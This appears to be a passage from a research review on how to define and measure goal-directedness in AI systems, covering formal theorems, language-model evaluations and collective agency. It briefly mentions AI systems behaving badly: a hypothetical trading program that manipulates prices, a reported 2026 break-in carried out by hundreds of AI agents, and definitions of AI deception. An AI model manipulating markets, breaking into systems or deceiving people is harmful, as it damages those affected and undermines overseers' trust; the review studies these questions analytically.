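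Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, extend the point about variables. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. All of these goals predict the same run, and an investigator could keep adding detail indefinitely. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures describe the fit between a system and somebody's model of it, and so can't be objective. Further tests can reduce the ambiguity. For example, an experimenter could swap the cheese for other food or feed the mouse beforehand. No finite set of tests will single out one goal, but the same is true of most scientific hypotheses.

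Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a grid with no cheese, is less convincing. They argue that the definition is too permissive because walking around at random in this grid is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. But MEG gives every policy there a score of zero. They acknowledge this and reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That seems harmless, since they are all goal-directed to degree zero.

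### Does every behaviour have a goal?

An investigator can always invent a goal that fits a system's behaviour, as with the broken thermostat. This problem arose in a dispute about coherence arguments, which hold that anyone with suitably consistent preferences acts as if maximising expected utility. Some people took these arguments to show that advanced AI would consistently work towards favoured outcomes. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disagreed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument: any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. For example, a robot that twitches at random maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else.

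*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) disagrees with Shah and argues that coherence still pushes systems towards having goals. That may be right, but it concerns how systems develop, and an investigator would still need a way to recognise which systems have developed goals.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a version of the worry in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. They pair a policy with an environment that responds to its actions and sometimes produces a success signal, which the system may not be able to see. A policy is optimal if it maximises the probability of at least one success. They show that a policy is deterministic exactly when it is the only optimal policy for some combination of environment and goal.

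The first half of the proof is that a policy that sometimes randomises can't be the only optimal one. Such a policy is a mixture of other policies, and its chance of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them must do as well. In the second half, McGregor and colleagues take a deterministic policy and build an environment in which any departure from it leads to "doom", a state from which success is impossible. This environment has to keep success uncertain and every input possible, because otherwise the system could do anything in some situations without lowering its chance of success.

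McGregor and colleagues call this in a sense a "no-go theorem" and present it as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues, because it means that an observer cannot recognise an agent by any special feature of optimal behaviour. The challenge is weaker than it sounds. Orseau and colleagues already accept that any system can be described as an agent or as a device, and they ask which description works better. The theorem also allows the investigator to attribute any beliefs to the system, including the belief that a single wrong movement would be disastrous. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a belief would ever be a useful explanation, and they say that their framework has no way to rank attributions. The theorem therefore shows that an account of agency needs some restriction on goals and beliefs, and the literature contains three candidates.

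MacDermott and colleagues restrict goals by leaving out the system's own actions. In CliffWorld, for example, utility depends only on which square the program occupies. Under this restriction, no goal fully predicts a robot that endlessly circles through four squares, because whatever values we assign to the squares, shuttling between the best neighbouring pair does at least as well in the long run. But the restriction fails if goals can refer to whole paths. Without wind, a path reveals every move, so a goal that rewards one exact path amounts to a goal that rewards an exact list of moves.

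A penalty on complex goals deals with that case. The doom goal has to spell out the entire policy, so it is no shorter than a mechanical description and explains nothing more. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use a related idea. They sample random reward functions that assign reward to only a few states or transitions, find near-optimal policies for them, and consider how much more likely a given policy is to arise this way than by random choice. They trained classifiers to estimate this in small artificial environments with ten states and four actions. The policies that scored as more goal-directed tended to stay in the same state less often and to keep more states within reach. The weakness of any such penalty is that somebody has to choose it, as with the doubled penalty in Orseau and colleagues' method.

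Neither restriction excludes the rock, because "keep the pipe dry" is a short goal about the water rather than the rock. If a modeller treats the rock's size as a choice among many sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe, the rock gets the maximum MEG score.

Testing behaviour under intervention, as the causal definition does, excludes the doom goal, but the intervention has to change how the environment works and let the system adapt while the proposed goal stays fixed. Showing the system new inputs isn't enough, because McGregor and colleagues' theorem holds even if the investigator knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. If the cheese moves permanently to the left and the mouse learns to go left, the goal "get the cheese" predicts the change, while "go right or be doomed" doesn't.

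Intervention works best with a penalty on complexity. Without one, a critic could treat the mouse's learning as part of its policy and write a longer doom goal that covers both cases. The penalty would count against this goal because the critic would have to lengthen it after every experiment, while "get the cheese" would stay the same. MacDermott and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, computing MEG on behaviour under interventions to separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit. This would make the measure more trustworthy, but it would also require the experiments that the predictive strategy seemed to avoid.

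### Looking inside the system

Another way to narrow down the possible goals is to require that they match something inside the system, as Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo did in 2022. As McGregor and colleagues describe it, an investigator interprets each internal state of a machine as a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the hidden states of its surroundings. When the machine receives an input and changes state, the new state's belief must be the one that Bayes' rule gives. The machine's actions must also be the best ones for some reward, given those beliefs.

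A system's internal states limit which beliefs an investigator can attribute to it. For example, imagine a mouse with only two memory states, "left" and "right", which record the side where it last smelled cheese. One interpretation is that the mouse believes its nose is right 90% of the time and the cheese stays where it is. Starting from even odds, smelling cheese on the left once should then make the mouse 90% confident that the cheese is there, and smelling it there again should make it about 99% confident. This interpretation fails because a single memory state can't stand for both levels of confidence. The memory states do fit an interpretation in which the mouse believes that its nose is infallible and that the cheese may move between sniffs. McGregor and colleagues note that the formal conditions for interpreting a system as having consistent beliefs are fairly weak, and that such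 interpretations are never unique.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a neural network's goal can be read directly from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from each network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that goals aren't directly encoded, because very different weights can serve the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because the networks were trained only to separate two clouds of points. Xu and Rivera had some success reading goals from a language model's activations, the signals inside a network while it runs, instead of its weights.

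A mouse study that Rajcic and Søgaard cite gives a better reason for caution. El-Gaby and colleagues found that mice had learned a task's general structure and that their brain activity tracked their progress through it. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly, in which case a search for the stored goal would find nothing.

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi reject this family of accounts, including Biehl and Virgo's and the causal definition. They argue that predicting what a system will do is different from finding the mechanism that produces its behaviour, and that a theory in which beliefs and desires don't cause anything can't explain action. They want a theory that also covers systems that switch goals, generate their own goals and initiate their own actions. They are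 right about prediction, since knowing that AlphaGo's goal is to win doesn't tell us how it picks a move. It is less clear that this counts against MEG, which MacDermott and colleagues offer as a measure of how goal-directed a system is, not as an explanation of how it works. The objection fits the causal definition even less well, because that definition depends on what happens when an experimenter changes the causes.

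Mechanism matters for predicting what a system will do in new conditions, because two systems with different mechanisms can behave identically for years and then diverge. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues accepted that understanding a network's internal algorithm might reveal its goals more reliably than watching its behaviour, but they judged behavioural methods more practical. They hope to combine the two approaches by applying MEG to utility functions defined over a network's hidden states.

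## Whether the definitions find the agents that matter for safety

### Frozen policies and inherited agency

Awkwardly, the causal definition generally doesn't count a trained reinforcement learning policy as an agent, though it does count the training process. Kenton and colleagues reason from the example of a thermostat, which doesn't adapt if it is rewired to an air conditioner. They count it as an agent only together with its design process, because the designers would have made a different device if they had known about the rewiring. They say much the same about reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the policy's parameters usually stop changing once training ends.

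Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider the creation process "may seem inconvenient", but they think it reveals something important, that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Everitt extended the idea to living things in a comment on their forum post. He suggested that evolution would have given us different spinal reflexes in a different environment, so a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, and that an ant's decision to fight for its queen is probably similar. He contrasted these with "proper agents" such as humans, which are agentic in themselves because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He described these thoughts as half-developed.

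The harm comes from the deployed system, not the training process. Suppose a trading program learned during training to make money by manipulating prices. It will keep manipulating them after its developers stop training it. Its history is evidence of what it will do, since training selected it for making money. But a trained system often doesn't adopt the goal it was trained on, and those cases worry safety researchers most. If we attribute agency only to the training process, we may study the wrong goal.

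Language models are harder to classify because they can adapt while their parameters stay fixed. If a user tells a capable model that the "save" and "delete" buttons have swapped functions, the model will press the other button. Its policy hasn't changed if we define the policy as its parameters, which makes the model as fixed as the trading program. But if the policy is the rule the model follows for the rest of the conversation, it has changed because the buttons' effects changed, which is the kind of adaptation that counts toward agency.

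The second reading seems better, because Kenton and colleagues' own bandit algorithm also has fixed code. The algorithm counts as an agent because its later choices depend on its earlier rewards. A conversation can carry the same kind of information from one attempt to the next, so a language model that learns from its failures within a conversation should count as an agent during that conversation. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) treats adaptation similarly. It studies agents that cope with a changed environment without retraining, and represents this by giving the policy a description of the change as an extra input.

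A system needs only one adaptive response to meet the causal definition, so we learn little about how dangerous a language model is by calling it an agent in this sense. A system that adapts well to a very wide range of changes is more interesting, because it must have learned a lot about the world.

### What broad competence requires

Richens and Everitt prove a precise version of this claim. Their agent makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. An experimenter can make "local" interventions, which replace a variable's value with some function of that value, such as a constant or its opposite, and can choose among such interventions at random. The agent's regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible. The theorem assumes that:

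- the agent's decision doesn't affect the environmental variables that determine its utility, as in forecasting or diagnosis;
- the best decision depends on how the environment works;
- the investigator knows the utility function;
- the agent knows which intervention is in force, and its regret is at most *δ* under every mixture of local interventions.

For almost all such environments, the policies of an agent with zero regret determine the exact causal graph and the joint probabilities of all the variables that influence utility. If *δ* is above zero, an investigator can recover an approximate model, which may leave out weak causal links. The error in each probability is at most *γ*(*δ*), which is proportional to *δ* when *δ* is small.

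The proof finds the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent earns one point for correctly guessing whether a lawn is wet. An experimenter turns the sprinkler on, then dries the lawn with probability *α*. If the sprinkler wets the lawn with probability *θ*, the chance of a wet lawn is (1 − *α*)*θ*, and a perfect agent switches its guess to "dry" when this falls below one half. If it switches at *α* = 0.375, the experimenter can infer from its guesses alone that *θ* is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Repeating the experiment with the sprinkler off shows how much the sprinkler changes the chance of a wet lawn.

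Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under these changes. They expected the result to extend to decisions that affect the environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on that case.

A companion theorem concerns agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with finitely many states, which the agent can fully observe. Its rules stay the same over time, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, its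 policy determines an estimate *P̂* with

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For a mouse on ice that lands where it intends with probability 0.75, an agent with *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 101 yields an estimate of that probability accurate to within about 0.065. Raising *n* to 10,001 reduces the margin to 0.0065. Even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals, although that model may contain little information about rare events.

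To extract the agent's estimate of *P*, the investigator has it try to go right from the middle square 100 times, returning there after each try. The agent can choose between two goals, landing on the right at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. As the investigator raises *r*, a perfect agent switches from the second goal to the first at about *r* = 75, from which the investigator can infer that *P* is about 0.75.

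The requirement for long goals matters because, as Richens and colleagues prove, an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve at the next step reveals nothing about these probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

An experiment tested a version of the extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely on some goals, so they didn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. The extracted models still had low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can't fully observe.

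These results reveal little about a system's internal structure. The information must be somewhere inside the system, because its internal activity produces its policy, but the system might not use that information to plan. In principle, an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem. John Wentworth's "selection theorems" are more ambitious about structure. They are meant to show what kinds of agents evolution or training tends to produce, whereas Richens and his co-authors assume the agent is competent, however it became so.

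We learn even less about goals from the theorems. The 2024 theorem requires the investigator to know the agent's utility function, and the 2025 theorem requires the investigator to supply the goal. Levine notes that without further assumptions, we can't recover both an agent's goal and its world model from behaviour, because many pairs fit the same behaviour equally well. The theorems therefore give us reason to expect a very general agent to know how to bring about many outcomes, but no way to tell which it will choose.

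### Testing language models

Researchers can at least test how hard a language model works towards a goal that someone gives it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Unlike MEG, their measure tries to separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability:

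GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full capability − random performance)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17.5 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is then (16.5 − 15)/(17.5 − 15) = 0.6. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has.

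To estimate full capability, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately and simulated how well a model would do if it used all of them. They gave the models four tasks with three to five simulated blocks:

- **Information gathering.** Build the tallest two-block tower, using measurements with a typical error of 10%. The model can measure each block as often as it likes.
- **Cognitive effort.** Given the exact heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
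- **Plan and execute.** Build those two towers, despite random changes to 20% of actions and occasional distracting passages from Wikipedia.
- **Combined.** Do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. None was clearly fully goal-directed on the information-gathering or combined tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a suboptimal tower without taking them.

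Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. Models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something about the model as well as the task. But the method assumes that models try their hardest on the separate skills, and it tests only the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained a model to finish quickly, so a model that skips measurements could be pursuing that goal instead.

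These results are now old. Levine reports that by May 2026, the best AI systems could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled human around sixteen hours. This measures capability, but systems that can do this probably no longer routinely neglect to measure a block twice.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies both the behaviour and the internals of a small model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, as it navigates grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to the model's performance, as we would expect if it was pursuing the goal square. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards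 the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games.

They also trained small neural networks to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. The best of these identified about 70–75% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and its goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, the real grid still predicted the model's moves better overall (about 87% versus 82.5%), which weakens this evidence. When the researchers tried to alter the model's internal picture, its behaviour changed only if they edited all its layers at once, and they haven't yet shown that the model uses the grid they reconstructed.

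### The model or the character

Even if a language model's behaviour is clearly goal-directed, the goal might belong to a character it is playing. Simulator theory holds that a model trained to predict text can simulate many characters, some of which are agents, without itself being an agent with a consistent goal. For example, the same model can continue a speech by a miser or one by a saint.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop a version of this view for chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that models learn to simulate diverse characters during their initial training on text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, people who talk to a chatbot are talking to something like a character in a story.

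The persona selection view would be incomplete if later training also gave the model goals of its own. Marks and colleagues contrast two pictures of the model in their post on this view. In one, it is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant without having any aims for it. They are unsure how complete their account is, and Anthropic's shorter presentation of the work, *The persona selection model*, also leaves open whether later training creates agency independent of the characters.

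A goal that persists across characters would be evidence against the simulator view. Suppose a model playing a miser, a saint and a chess coach kept steering conversations towards the same outcome, and changed its methods when an experimenter blocked the old ones. If none of the characters had a reason to want that outcome, the model itself would be the better candidate for the agent. For many safety purposes, though, it doesn't much matter whether the agent is the model or the character, because a character with access to a real bank account can spend real money either way.

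### Groups as agents

Agency can also belong to a group when no member has the group's goal. In the actor-critic system, let *R* be the reward and *Y* the critic's prediction of the reward for the action that the actor chooses. The actor's utility is *Y*, and the critic's is −(*R* − *Y*)², which is highest when the prediction is accurate. Neither has the reward itself as its utility, but the system as a whole pursues reward. If one action earns 3 and another earns 5, an accurate critic predicts those rewards and the actor picks the second action. If an experimenter swaps the rewards, the critic's predictions change and the actor switches to the first.

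Kenton and colleagues didn't prove that their simpler, single-agent diagram of this system was legitimate. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) supply the missing argument in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. An investigator specifies how to translate variables and interventions from the detailed model into the simple one. The simple model is faithful if intervening in the detailed model and translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and applying it in the simple model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model without the critic passes this test, and that its actor maximises the true reward.

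They also prove that a high-level variable can't be a non-trivial agent if none of the mechanisms that make it up responds to any other mechanism and the translation preserves all the information that feeds into the variable. So we can't turn a pile of rocks into an agent by describing it as a group. But the result makes it more important how we classify language models. If we treat each model's fixed parameters as its mechanism, a group of models could never be a collective agent under these conditions, however well they coordinated by exchanging messages. That seems like a good reason to count adaptation within a conversation when we classify them.

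Jørgensen and colleagues then used a simulation to ask when a country behaves like a single agent. In the simulation, 1,000 citizens across five countries voted on how much their country should pollute. Each citizen benefited from some pollution at home but suffered from the world total. The researchers changed citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the resulting equilibrium. They tried to predict this equilibrium with a simpler model that treated each country as one agent. A neural network translated changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the country's preferences. For comparison, they used a baseline that predicted pollution would stay the same.

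| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (voters pay for the costs their votes impose on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator (one random citizen decides) | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

It makes sense that a country with a random dictator is hard to model as one agent, since its apparent goal depends on who gets picked. The successes are less informative because predicting no change is a weak baseline. A neural network that predicted pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, might have done just as well. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, and it shows that their framework can produce different results for different institutions.

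Hundreds of AI agents acted together in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, and Levine notes that investigators relied on transcripts of the agents' reasoning to understand what happened.

### Intention and deception

Knowing that a system is an agent doesn't tell us which effects of its actions it intended. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues propose a causal definition of intention in which, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been willing to act differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. A mouse that makes a noise while running for cheese might stay put if the cheese were guaranteed, but it would still run if only the noise were guaranteed, so the noise is a side effect. Ward and colleagues then define deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that safety methods built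 on such definitions are commonly criticized for requiring a causal model of the environment, which is usually hard to learn. They reply that a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned one, which investigators could extract. But their extraction method requires knowing the agent's utility function, and an investigator who suspects deception is unlikely to know that.
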